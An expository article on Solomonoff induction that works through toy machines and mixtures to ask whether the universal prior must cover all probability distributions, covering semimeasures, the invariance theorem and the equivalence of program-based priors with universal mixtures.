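# Solomonoff induction: does it require a universal distribution over all possible probability distributions?

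## What is Solomonoff induction, and what exactly is being asked about it?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It takes the beginning of a sequence of bits, considers every computer program that could have produced it, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and derives a probability for the next bit from the weighted programs. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) developed it in the early 1960s. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, so researchers mostly use the theory as an ideal to compare with methods that computers can run.

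Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), who advocate Solomonoff induction, write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can now regard the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference as solved. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, Bayesian philosophers more usually hold that no prior is universal. They reason that everyone has to start from some prior, meaning the probabilities held before any data arrive, and that every prior contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Whether Solomonoff's prior is an exception depends on what a prior has to cover to count as universal.

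### The prediction task

A source emits bits one at a time. At each step, a predictor uses the bits so far to give a probability that the next one is 1.

Most questions about the future fit this form. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, can be converted into sequence prediction. Once past observations are encoded as a string, "will the next raven be black?" becomes a question about how the string continues. They add that only the predictions matter to someone making decisions, since a model of the past is useful only for what it implies about future observations. This leaves open the possibility that a predictor might do well without ever identifying the source.

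The "probability distributions" of the title question are distributions over whole sequences, and the technical name for one is a measure. A measure μ assigns a probability to every finite string of bits, namely the probability that the sequence begins with that string. It has to meet two conditions. The empty string gets probability 1, and each string's probability equals the sum of those of its two one-bit extensions:

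μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x).

The probability that a 1 follows the string x is then μ(x1) divided by μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of length n has probability 1/2ⁿ. A measure can also put all its probability on a single sequence, such as all 1s or the binary digits of π. The probability of each bit can depend on all the bits before it.

### A mixture of three hypotheses

Someone who does not know the source can write down several candidate measures, give each a weight, and average them. The result is a mixture, written ξ:

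ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The starting weights are the prior. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The mixture's next prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, using the new weights.

Take three hypotheses with a weight of one third each, and suppose that the data are 1111.

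| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of 1111 | Weight after 1111 | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ones | 1/3 | 1 | 72.5% | 1 |
| Fair coin | 1/3 | 1/16 | 4.5% | 1/2 |
| Coin giving ones three times in four | 1/3 | 81/256 | 22.9% | 3/4 |

Averaging the last column using the weights beside it gives a probability of about 92% for another 1. If a 0 comes next instead, the weight of the all-ones hypothesis drops permanently to zero. The biased coin then has about 72% of the weight and the fair coin 28%, and the probability of a 1 after that falls to 68%.

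The standard measure of how good such predictions are in this field is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half, zero if it was one, and infinite if it was zero. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the total loss on a string x is −log μ(x).

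On 1111, the all-ones hypothesis has a total loss of 0 bits, the biased coin 1.66, the fair coin 4 and the mixture 1.12. The mixture's regret relative to the all-ones hypothesis, meaning its extra loss on the same sequence, is therefore 1.12 bits. This regret cannot exceed 1.58 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3, however long the sequence is. The mixture gives each hypothesis a weight of one third, so ξ(x) is at least a third of μ(x) for every string x, and taking logarithms turns the factor of 3 into a fixed limit on the extra loss. In Sterkenburg's general form of this bound, the regret relative to any hypothesis is at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. The bound holds for every sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

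This comparison covers only the hypotheses on the list, though. If the same mixture is given the alternating sequence 101010…, the second bit rules out the all-ones hypothesis. The fair coin then steadily gains weight relative to the biased one, and the predictions approach one half. The mixture does nearly as well as the best of its three hypotheses, but it never learns the obvious alternating pattern. An obvious remedy is a longer list, and Solomonoff in effect proposed making the list as long as computation allows.

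### Where computability comes in

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows a finite list of instructions with unlimited memory and time. A function is computable if some Turing machine calculates it. Church's hypothesis is that this formal notion captures everything an algorithm, in the ordinary sense of the word, could do. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts*, Zvonkin and Levin describe the hypothesis as generally accepted. It is not a theorem because the ordinary sense of "algorithm" has no formal definition. Much of the difficulty in the theory arises because some programs run for ever without producing an answer, and no program can tell in every case which ones will.

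Zvonkin and Levin call a measure computable if a program can take any string and any number n and return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the string's probability. All the measures mentioned so far are computable. An example of one that isn't is a coin whose probability of landing 1 encodes which programs halt. With all programs numbered, the nth binary digit of this probability is 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. This is a valid measure, with independent flips and a fixed bias. But a program that could approximate the bias to any accuracy could read off its digits and so decide which programs halt, which no program can do.

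Every program is a finite text, so a numbered list of all programs exists, and therefore so does a list of all computable measures (whether a program could print the second list is a separate question). If the measures are given positive weights that add up to one, the sum that defined the three-hypothesis mixture also defines a mixture of all computable measures.

### A short history

Solomonoff had the idea in 1960 and published it in full in 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) sets out four models of induction for extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols. One, explicitly Bayesian, gives each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (one that can imitate any other) output it. Solomonoff had strong heuristic arguments that three of the models were equivalent but was not certain about the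 remaining one, and he offered few rigorous results. Sterkenburg points out that one of the four models is a mixture over the computable measures, and that Solomonoff already noted that this mixture is not itself computable. The 1964 paper therefore already included both weights on machine inputs and weights on probability measures.

In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently developed a closely related idea, measuring the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He publicised Solomonoff's earlier work when he learned of it, and for years that work was better known in the Soviet Union than in the United States. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin supplied the rigorous framework around 1970. The 1970 survey by Zvonkin and Levin contains Levin's theorem that a universal object of the required kind exists within a class somewhat wider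 than the computable measures.

The theory still lacked a proof that it predicts well. In a later lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, Solomonoff recalls that his early criterion was that if a probabilistic algorithm with a finite description generates the data, the predictor's probabilities should come very close to the algorithm's. At first he could not show that his method met this criterion. In 1968 a journal asked him to review a manuscript by David Willis, which defined his system exactly and proved a weaker result about its errors. Solomonoff improved on that result and in 1978 published what he called the convergence theorem, which bounds the total expected squared error of the predictions.

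### What the question could mean

The phrase "a distribution over all possible probability distributions" has two levels. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over sequences, and the prior assigns weights to the hypotheses. Solomonoff formulated his Bayesian model in terms of machine inputs, but many later descriptions start with a prior over distributions. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, for example, defines the method as considering every computable algorithm that gives a probability distribution over future data and weighting these algorithms by simplicity. This makes the theory sound like a distribution over distributions, which raises the question of how many distributions it must include.

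Solomonoff distinguished two senses of "universal", so the word alone does not settle the question. In the sense he used, the errors go to zero quickly for data generated by any algorithm with a short description. In the other sense, a single universal distribution is useful for all problems. He called this a half-truth, because the distribution will eventually work, but on most problems the errors will shrink very slowly. Both senses concern data generated by an algorithm.

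The strongest requirement would be that the prior cover every probability distribution, including a coin whose bias encodes which programs halt. A method free of all assumptions about the world seems to need this, since the world might follow any distribution the prior left out.

A weaker requirement is that the prior cover every computable distribution, but there is a dispute about what this restriction means. As a claim about the world, it is still an assumption. Sterkenburg argues that calling the resulting method truly universal means holding that only computably generated sequences will ever occur, a position he finds hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, is not under the computability restrictions that bind statisticians. But the restriction can also apply only to predictors. Every measure gives a rule for predicting,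 so the computable measures correspond to the prediction methods that anyone could actually program. The aim is then to do nearly as well as the best of those methods on any sequence, which is the kind of guarantee that the regret bound gives.

It might also be enough for the prior to include the true distribution, the one that generates the data. If the source is the coin that gives ones three times in four, the three-hypothesis mixture already contains it, and a thousand more hypotheses would only spread the starting weight more thinly. When the true source is among the hypotheses, this is called the realizable case. But nobody knows beforehand which distribution is the true one, so the reason for using a large prior may be just to make sure it includes that distribution, rather than to represent every possibility.

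All three requirements rest on the assumption that the whole source must be covered. Suppose that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the remaining bits come from a process that no program can compute. No list of computable measures includes the whole source, yet half of the bits follow a simple rule. Ordinary prediction is often like this. A harbour master can forecast the tides from a logbook without any theory of the ships recorded in it. This raises the further question of whether a predictor of Solomonoff's kind needs a correct hypothesis about the entire sequence before it can learn the part that follows a rule.

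## How does the universal prior weight hypotheses by program length?

Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive prior weight, because the total would exceed one, so some must start with more weight than others. Solomonoff's prior favors short programs because it treats each bit of a program as the result of a fair coin flip.

### Coin flips as input

The computer here is a monotone machine, a Turing machine that reads its input bits one at a time and writes output bits that it can never retract. It can start writing before it has read all its input, and it can go on writing forever.

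A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. Leon Lang explains the usual construction in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. The input contains the length of a description of the machine to imitate, then the description itself, then that machine's own input. The universal machine uses the length to find where the description ends. With a five-bit description, the input could begin 1110101. The three ones and the zero indicate that the next three bits are a length, and 101 is five in binary. A code that marks its own end in this way is called self-delimiting.

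Now suppose that someone tosses a fair coin for each input bit. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x, which is how Hutter defines it in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The coin produces any particular ten-bit input with probability 1/2¹⁰, and in general an input p has probability 2^(−length(p)). So M(x) is a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal inputs p that make the machine's output begin with x.

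An input is minimal for x if it makes the machine print x but would not do so without its last bit. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* includes this condition "to prevent double counting". Suppose the input 10 makes a machine print ones forever. Then 100 and 101 also lead to an output beginning with 111, because the machine never reads past the first two bits. But every run of tosses that begins with 100 or 101 also begins with 10, so its probability is already included in the sum.

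The condition also keeps the total probability of the minimal inputs for x at or below one. None of them is the beginning of another, so a run of tosses can start with at most one of them. Each run produces a single output, which cannot begin with two different strings of the same length. The values of M for the eight three-bit strings therefore add up to at most one.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same weights from a principle of indifference, giving every input of some large length ℓ an equal probability of 2^(−ℓ). A three-bit program does the same thing whichever of the 2^(ℓ−3) possible paddings follows it, so its total probability is 2^(ℓ−3) × 2^(−ℓ), or 1/8. A four-bit program has half as many paddings and gets 1/16. They see this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, though Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the predictions are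 good.

### A toy machine

On a universal machine, infinitely many minimal inputs contribute to each string, so nobody can write out the sum. A machine with only three commands is easier to follow:

- 0 prints zeros forever.
- 10 prints ones forever.
- 11 copies the rest of the input to the output.

This machine is not universal, because no finite input makes it print 010101… forever. But its version of M works the same way.

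| Output begins with | Minimal inputs | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 and 110 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 |
| 1 | 10 and 111 | 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 |
| 111 | 10 and 11111 | 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32 |
| 1111 | 10 and 111111 | 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64 |
| 01 | 1101 | 1/16 |
| 011 | 11011 | 1/32 |

After 111, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(1111)/M(111) = (17/64)/(9/32) = 17/18, or about 0.944. Most of the weight is now on the command that prints only ones, because it has two bits, while copying 111 takes five.

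After the output 01, both commands that print a constant sequence are ruled out. Only the copying command is left, and it uses exactly one more coin toss for each further bit of output. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore 1/32 divided by 1/16, which is one half. The copying command outputs the coin tosses unchanged, so it serves as the fair-coin hypothesis even though nothing in the machine is random.

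M(111) is slightly more than the 1/4 that comes from its shortest input, because copying adds 1/32. Rathmanner and Hutter treat this kind of extra as negligible on a universal machine too, and write that M(x) is approximately 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for x. Sterkenburg notes that the match is not exact, even up to a constant factor, because the many longer inputs can add up to a significant amount. The definition does give shorter programs more weight, but weighting each string by its shortest program alone is only an approximation.

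The toy machine is simple enough to list everything it can do. On a universal machine, the only way to estimate M(x) is to run all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps each in turn, and add an input's weight when it prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x) and never falls, so M is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. However, there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is, because some programs that have printed nothing so far may still print x later.

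### Lost probability, and how to repair it

We can change the last command so that 110 copies the rest of the input and 111 makes the machine print nothing, whatever follows. The first bit of output is then 0 if the input begins with 0 or 1100, which has probability 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. It is 1 if the input begins with 10 or 1101, which has probability 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. These probabilities add up to 7/8. The remaining 1/8 is the probability that the input begins with 111, in which case there is no output.

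On the changed machine, then, the empty string has probability 1 but its two one-bit extensions share only 7/8. This makes M a semimeasure rather than a measure, because it satisfies only the weaker condition

M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x).

The changed toy machine loses probability only at the start, but a universal machine loses it after every string. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains, for any string s, some programs print s and then either stop or run forever without printing anything else. These programs count towards M(s) but not towards M(s0) or M(s1).

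No procedure can identify all such programs, so they can't simply be left out of the sum. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might print its next bit on the following step, and deciding in general whether it ever will is as hard as deciding which programs halt.

Solomonoff instead repairs the predictions. He divides M of each one-bit extension by the sum of the two:

probability of 1 after x = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

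On the changed machine, dividing by the sum turns 9/16 and 5/16 into 9/14 and 5/14, so the first bit is 0 with probability 0.643 and 1 with probability 0.357. After 111, the probabilities for the next bit already sum to 1, so the probability of another 1 is 33/34, or about 0.971, with or without the division. This is higher than the original 0.944 because the copying command is now one bit longer and starts with half as much weight. Multiplying the normalised predictions gives a probability for every string, and these probabilities form a proper measure.

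After the division, a program can no longer approximate the result from below. Sterkenburg points out that the normalised version is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value but may go up and down on the way.

The lost probability can come arbitrarily close to 1. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) constructs a sequence on which M's unnormalised predictions for 0 and 1 add up to almost zero at some steps. The sequence is built in blocks, each a string after which M loses nearly all its probability, by a wide enough margin to outweigh the contribution of earlier blocks. At the end of the nth block, the two predictions add up to at most a constant times 2^(−n). Using these predictions directly would give a log loss of roughly n bits or more on the next bit, whether it was a 0 or a 1. Normalising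 them avoids this, though some authors prefer to keep the lost probability and interpret it as the chance that the sequence ends.

### What M predicts after a long run of ones

On the original toy machine, the probability of a 0 after n ones is 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2). After twenty ones, this is less than one in two million, and each additional 1 roughly halves it. M on a universal machine gives a 0 a much higher probability, because a universal machine can run programs of the form "print n ones, then a zero". The toy machine can produce the same output only by copying out the whole string.

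The length of such a program depends on how hard it is to specify n. K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes the number n. Adding a fixed number of bits for the instruction to print the ones and the zero gives the whole program. After n ones, the probability that M gives to a zero turns out to be about

2^(−K(n)),

up to a constant factor that does not depend on n.

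The probability of a zero after n ones is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because the program just described contributes that much to M(1ⁿ0), where 1ⁿ stands for n ones in a row. Dividing by M(1ⁿ) to get the conditional probability cannot lower the value, since M(1ⁿ) is at most one.

Hutter proves the upper limit in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). None of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on is the beginning of another, so the weights M gives them add up to at most one. M(1ⁿ0) can therefore serve as the weight of the number n, and a program can approximate this weight from below. A standard theorem shows that no weighting of this kind can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor, since a number with a large weight would have a correspondingly short program. The predicted probability of a 0 after n ones is M(1ⁿ0) divided by M(1ⁿ). M(1ⁿ) is never less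 than the weight of the program that prints ones forever, so the division changes only the constant.

K(n) does not rise steadily with n. There are fewer than 2¹⁹ programs shorter than 19 bits, so more than half of the numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million) have a K(n) of at least 19. But some enormous numbers have very short programs. A program can specify 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by encoding 1,000 and raising two to that power. About 2 log₂ n bits are enough to encode any n, so 1,000 takes about 20 bits. Ignoring constants, the probability of a zero after 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ones is therefore at least about one in a million, compared with about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less after a typical number of ones of similar size.

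In a smaller example, Rathmanner and Hutter say that M gives a zero a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093 ones, because a million is the simpler number. Applied to ravens, this means that a non-black raven is slightly more probable under M after a round number of black ones.

They admit that this may seem absurd, but reply that the probability is almost negligible at both points. The total over all n is also finite, which limits how large and how frequent the peaks can be. And someone who has lost count of the ravens would have to average over many possible values of n, which would smooth out the peaks. They also argue that simple numbers are more likely to be significant because the world is full of structure, and they cite evidence that simple integers appear more often on the internet. This last argument seems to me the weakest defence of the raven case, since the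 people who write web pages like round numbers.

Because of the constant factor, the result does not guarantee that a zero is more probable after a million ones than after 982,093. A universal machine could have a very short command for 982,093. The all-ones sequence is also a favourable case. For a computable sequence in general, Hutter's upper limit on the probability of a wrong bit is 2^(−K(n)) multiplied by 2^(2L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence so far. If L is 100, the multiplier is 2²⁰⁰, and the limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until n has dozens of digits.

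### Which universal machine?

There are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own M, and the choice of machine affects the probabilities. The toy machine gives the first bit a 5/8 probability of being 0 only because its command for zeros is shorter than its command for ones. If the two commands swap codes, the probability falls to 3/8. The difference is much smaller later on. After 111, the probability of another 1 is 17/18 with the original codes and 33/34 with the swapped ones.

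For universal machines, the invariance theorem limits the difference. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff proved it in his two-part paper of 1964. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can imitate V after reading some fixed prefix of c bits, so any input that works on V also works on U with c extra bits in front. It follows that, for every string x,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

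The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. Predicting with U gives a total log loss at most c bits higher than predicting with V, however long the sequence is.

But c can be arbitrarily large. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter constructs, as part of a counterexample, a universal machine that behaves like an ordinary one only if its input begins with s ones, where s can be any number. Every other s-bit input makes it print either zeros forever or a run of zeros followed by a one. The machine is still universal because every ordinary program works on it with s ones in front, but those extra bits divide each program's weight by 2^s.

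A similar machine shows the effect on predictions. Suppose that a machine prints 111 and then zeros forever, unless its first 100 input bits are all ones, in which case it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest. After 111, it gives another 1 a probability of less than 2⁻⁹⁹. If the next bit is a 1, only the inputs that begin with 100 ones are left, and from then on the predictions match the ordinary machine's exactly. Over the whole sequence, the log loss is 100 bits higher than with the ordinary machine. But the designer could have made the machine print a million ones before the zeros, and then the bad prediction would have come after a million correct predictions.

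If two machines are fixed and the sequence keeps growing, their average log losses per bit approach each other. But Sterkenburg notes that if the string is fixed first, one can choose two machines that give it probabilities in any ratio.

On data from a computable source, the predictions of universal priors based on different machines converge with probability one. The ratio between two such priors is bounded but can keep fluctuating, and Sterkenburg reports that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences and that the predictions become independent of it as the sequence grows, which is too strong if it is meant to cover every sequence.

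### Is the prior subjective?

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the choice of universal machine a big open question. The complaint is that choosing a machine amounts to choosing which hypotheses count as simple. Two people with different machines can disagree about the next bit as sharply as any two Bayesians with different priors, although Rathmanner and Hutter describe the prior as "completely objective".

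Solomonoff accepted this. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he treats the choice of machine as a way to include a researcher's prior knowledge. Someone who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short codes, which shortens the programs that use them and reduces the expected error. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and that he considered subjectivity desirable and necessary. This position gives up the claim to a uniquely correct prior, but every universal machine still gives every computable sequence a nonzero probability.

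Rathmanner and Hutter prefer to put the prior knowledge into the data. If the sequence to be predicted comes after an encoding of everything science already knows, the whole string is long, so the choice of machine should make little difference. This argument holds for a machine chosen without looking at the encoding, but it fails for one designed to predict wrongly immediately after the encoding ends, and the invariance theorem does not exclude such machines.

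Another approach is to allow only natural machines, for example those that a short program on some reference machine can imitate. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This would replace a convention with a physical quantity, but one would still need to argue that messages that small machines can compute deserve a higher prior probability.

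Neth raises a further difficulty in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), where he contrasts "natural" universal machines with "gruesome" ones. The term refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. For the ideal predictor, the difference between the two kinds of machine almost surely disappears in the long run. But nobody can run the ideal predictor, and Neth shows that the difference may last forever for computable approximations to it.

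## Is a weighting of programs already a weighting of probability distributions?

Defining M as a sum over programs does not look equivalent to starting with a prior over distributions. A program drops out of the sum at its first wrong bit, whereas a hypothesis that gives each bit a probability can survive an unlikely one. In Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), one character has heard that the two versions give the same answers but says he can't see why.

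The versions agree because a program can keep reading input while it prints, as the toy machine's copying command does when it acts as a fair coin. The beginning of the input can specify a rule, and the rest can supply the random choices the rule needs. Grouping the programs by their beginnings turns the sum over programs into a sum over distributions.

### From programs to distributions

The mixture ξ has the same form as the three-hypothesis mixture, but its list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. All the weights are positive, and they add up to at most one. The list includes every computable measure and also semimeasures that lose probability. If it left those out, no program could print the whole list. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) calls ξ a universal mixture and requires that a program can approximate the weights from below. This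 makes ξ lower semicomputable too, so ξ is on its own list.

To see that M is such a mixture, recall that a universal machine first reads a self-delimiting code for some machine and then runs that machine on the rest of the input. Write pᵢ for the code of machine i and r for the rest. The weight of the whole input is then a product:

2^(−length(pᵢ)) × 2^(−length(r)).

For each machine, add up the second factor over all the minimal r that make it print x. The total is the probability that machine i prints output beginning with x when it runs on fair coin flips. Calling this probability λᵢ(x) gives

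M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−length(pᵢ)) × λᵢ(x).

Each λᵢ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, for the same reasons M is. The weights add to at most one, because a run of coin tosses can begin with only one of the codes. On the toy machine with three commands, for instance, M is half the all-zeros measure plus a quarter of the all-ones measure plus a quarter of the fair coin.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* interprets the formula as a two-stage lottery in which the coin tosses first draw a set of probabilistic laws and then draw a history from those laws.

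### A biased coin made of fair tosses

Consider the coin that gives ones three times in four. A machine can imitate it by reading its input in pairs:

| Input pair | Output bit |
| --- | --- |
| 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 |

The machine prints 110 when its input is a pair from the last three rows, another pair from those rows, and then 00. Of the 64 six-bit inputs, 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 fit this pattern, and 9/64 equals 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, the biased coin's probability of producing 110. Although the machine is deterministic, counting its inputs this way gives every string the same probability as the biased coin does.

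Suppose the code for this machine has ten bits, so that its inputs start with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰. If the data are 1111, only 81 of the 256 possible eight-bit continuations print them, which leaves a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ × 81/256. Bayes' rule also multiplies the biased coin's weight by 81/256, the probability that the coin gave to 1111. Three quarters of the ways to continue each surviving input print another 1, so the prediction for the next bit also matches the coin's. Deleting every program that makes a mistake therefore has the same effect as multiplying a distribution's weight by the probability it gave to the data.

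Different machines can produce the same distribution. Another machine for this coin could print a 1 as soon as it reads a 1, and read another bit only after reading a 0. The total weight of a distribution is the sum of the weights of all the machines that produce it. *A Technical Introduction* uses this total as the prior weight of a hypothesis, instead of 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest description. A program probably can't approximate this total, even from below.

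### From distributions to programs

The formula for M shows that M is a mixture of lower semicomputable semimeasures. Proving that the mixture includes all of them requires finding a machine for each.

This is easiest for a computable measure μ. Treat the random input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. To imitate a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3, a machine prints 1 if the number is below 1/3 and 0 if it is above, reading only as many digits as it needs. If the first digit is 1, the number is at least 1/2, so the machine prints 0. If the first two digits are 00, the number is at most 1/4, so it prints 1. If they are 01, the number could be on either side of 1/3, so the machine reads another digit. The chance that the machine is still undecided halves with every digit. For the second output bit, the machine divides each of the two intervals in the same proportions. In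 general, each string x gets an interval of length μ(x), which the machine divides between x0 and x1.

For a lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, the machine can't calculate the lengths in advance. But it can run the program that approximates ν from below, and assign more inputs to a string each time the approximation rises. Here is how this could go for the first output bit:

| New information about ν | Newly assigned inputs | Output |
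| --- | --- | --- |
| ν(1) is at least 1/2 | those beginning with 0 | 1 |
| ν(0) is at least 1/8 | those beginning with 100 | 0 |
| ν(1) is at least 5/8 | those beginning with 101 | 1 |
| ν(1) is at least 3/4 | those beginning with 110 | 1 |

If the approximations never rise again, inputs beginning with 111 print nothing, and the machine loses probability 1/8, exactly as ν does.

Longer strings work the same way, except that the inputs for x0 and x1 must not overlap and must come from those already assigned to x. These inputs suffice because ν(x0) and ν(x1) add up to at most ν(x). A monotone machine cannot retract what it has printed, but it never has to take back an assignment because the approximations never decrease.

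Levin outlined this proof in his 1970 survey with Zvonkin, and *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) gives it in full. At each stage, the machine compares how much probability a string still lacks with how much its parent string has available, and assigns the string as many inputs as both amounts allow. Later stages use longer inputs, which have smaller probabilities, so the remaining shortfall can be made arbitrarily small. In the limit, the machine prints x with probability exactly ν(x).

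Every semimeasure on the list therefore has a machine, and M is a mixture of all these semimeasures. We can also start with a mixture and build a universal machine for it. The machine must give each hypothesis codes whose weights add up to that hypothesis's weight in the mixture. For example, a hypothesis with weight 3/8 can get a two-bit code and a three-bit code, because 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. Other weights may need infinitely many codes, which the machine can add as it approximates the weight from below. A standard theorem guarantees that self-delimiting codes of the required lengths exist as long as the weights add up to at most one.

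Sterkenburg points out a small gap in the 2011 version of this argument by Wood and colleagues. Finding one machine for each semimeasure does not guarantee that every machine appears on the list, so the resulting machine might not be universal. To fix this, take any universal machine V. Its semimeasure must appear somewhere in the mixture, so V can be used as the machine for that semimeasure. The resulting machine can then imitate V, and therefore every other machine.

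### Which definitions give the same priors?

Earlier work had shown that a prior defined by programs and one defined as a universal mixture are equal up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the set of priors M defined by programs on universal machines is exactly the set of universal mixtures. The only exception is the empty string, which has probability 1 under M but slightly less under the mixture.

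Under a third definition, a universal prior is any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, whether or not it is a mixture of them. This gives a larger set. A prior ξ dominates a measure or semimeasure μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that ξ(x) is at least c times μ(x) for every string x. A universal mixture dominates everything on its list, with the weights as the constants.

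To show that some priors meet only this weaker definition, Wood and colleagues calculate a minimum for the probability M must lose. Any program whose output begins with a string x of length n can be made to stop after n bits by putting an instruction in front of it. The instruction takes K(n) bits, plus a fixed number that doesn't depend on x. So at every string of length n, M loses at least a fixed constant times 2^(−K(n)) of its probability to programs that stop there.

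They then take a dominant prior and change it so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and they halve the old probabilities of all strings of two or more bits. The new prior is never less than half of the old one, so it still dominates everything the old one did. But it loses no probability at the first bit, so it can't be a universal mixture.

A mixture has to lose probability wherever any of its components does, but a dominant prior only has to give each string enough probability. Young (2026) explains the example in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* by noting that a machine that always begins by printing a bit cannot imitate one that never prints anything.

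The regret bound uses only dominance, so the extra priors' additional log loss relative to each hypothesis is also bounded by a constant. Including every distribution as a component is therefore slightly more than good prediction requires.

### The weights are not unique

Many different sets of prior weights can produce the same mixture M, because some of the hypotheses on the list are themselves mixtures of others. The formula for M therefore doesn't determine a unique prior weight for each distribution. Suppose one hypothesis is "all zeros or all ones, with equal probability". Giving it a weight of 1/2 has the same effect on every prediction as giving 1/4 to all zeros and 1/4 to all ones.

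Sterkenburg uses this freedom to answer Hutter, who argued that the best weight for the hypothesis at position i on the list is 2^(−K(i)) because no permissible weights can exceed these by more than a constant factor. But the mixture with those weights is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is already a hypothesis in every universal mixture. If we divide its weight among its components, the hypothesis at each position i gets at least a fixed fraction of 2^(−K(i)), and no prediction changes. Every universal mixture can therefore be written with weights that are optimal in Hutter's sense, so this optimality can't single out one mixture as the best.

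Sterkenburg shows that we can also replace the fair coin flips with any computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The resulting set of priors is the same, provided that the measure gives each code of the universal machine a positive probability. For example, the input could come from a coin that gives ones three times in four. The input 00 would then have probability 1/16, while the longer input 1111 would have 81/256, about five times as much.

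Sterkenburg concludes that the usual appeals to indifference and to Occam's razor are weaker than they look. They depend on features of one way of writing the prior, in which inputs of equal length have equal probabilities and shorter inputs have higher ones. In a later chapter, he combines the results into a "representation theorem", which states that fair-coin input, other suitable input and direct mixtures all define the same set of priors.

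Every version still gives some hypotheses more weight than others, because infinitely many hypotheses can't all have equal weight. But the theorem doesn't imply that the favoured hypotheses are simple in any sense independent of the machine.

### Programs that read no further input

The equivalence depends on allowing programs to keep reading random input while they print. Many short descriptions of the theory mention only "programs that output the data" and don't specify whether this is allowed.

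Machine Learning Subwiki's *Variants of Solomonoff induction* compares definitions from several sources and finds that some of them sum over self-delimiting programs that print a string and halt. If each program counts only towards the exact string it prints, the sum is useless for predicting sequences. A program that halts after printing x can't also print a longer string that begins with x, so the conditional probability of every continuation is zero.

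The obvious repair is to count a program towards every string with which its output begins, and to allow it to print forever. Call the result S:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all self-contained programs p whose output begins with x.

Each self-contained program still has only one possible output. S is therefore a mixture of individual sequences, some of them finite, and none of its hypotheses is a random process such as a series of coin tosses.

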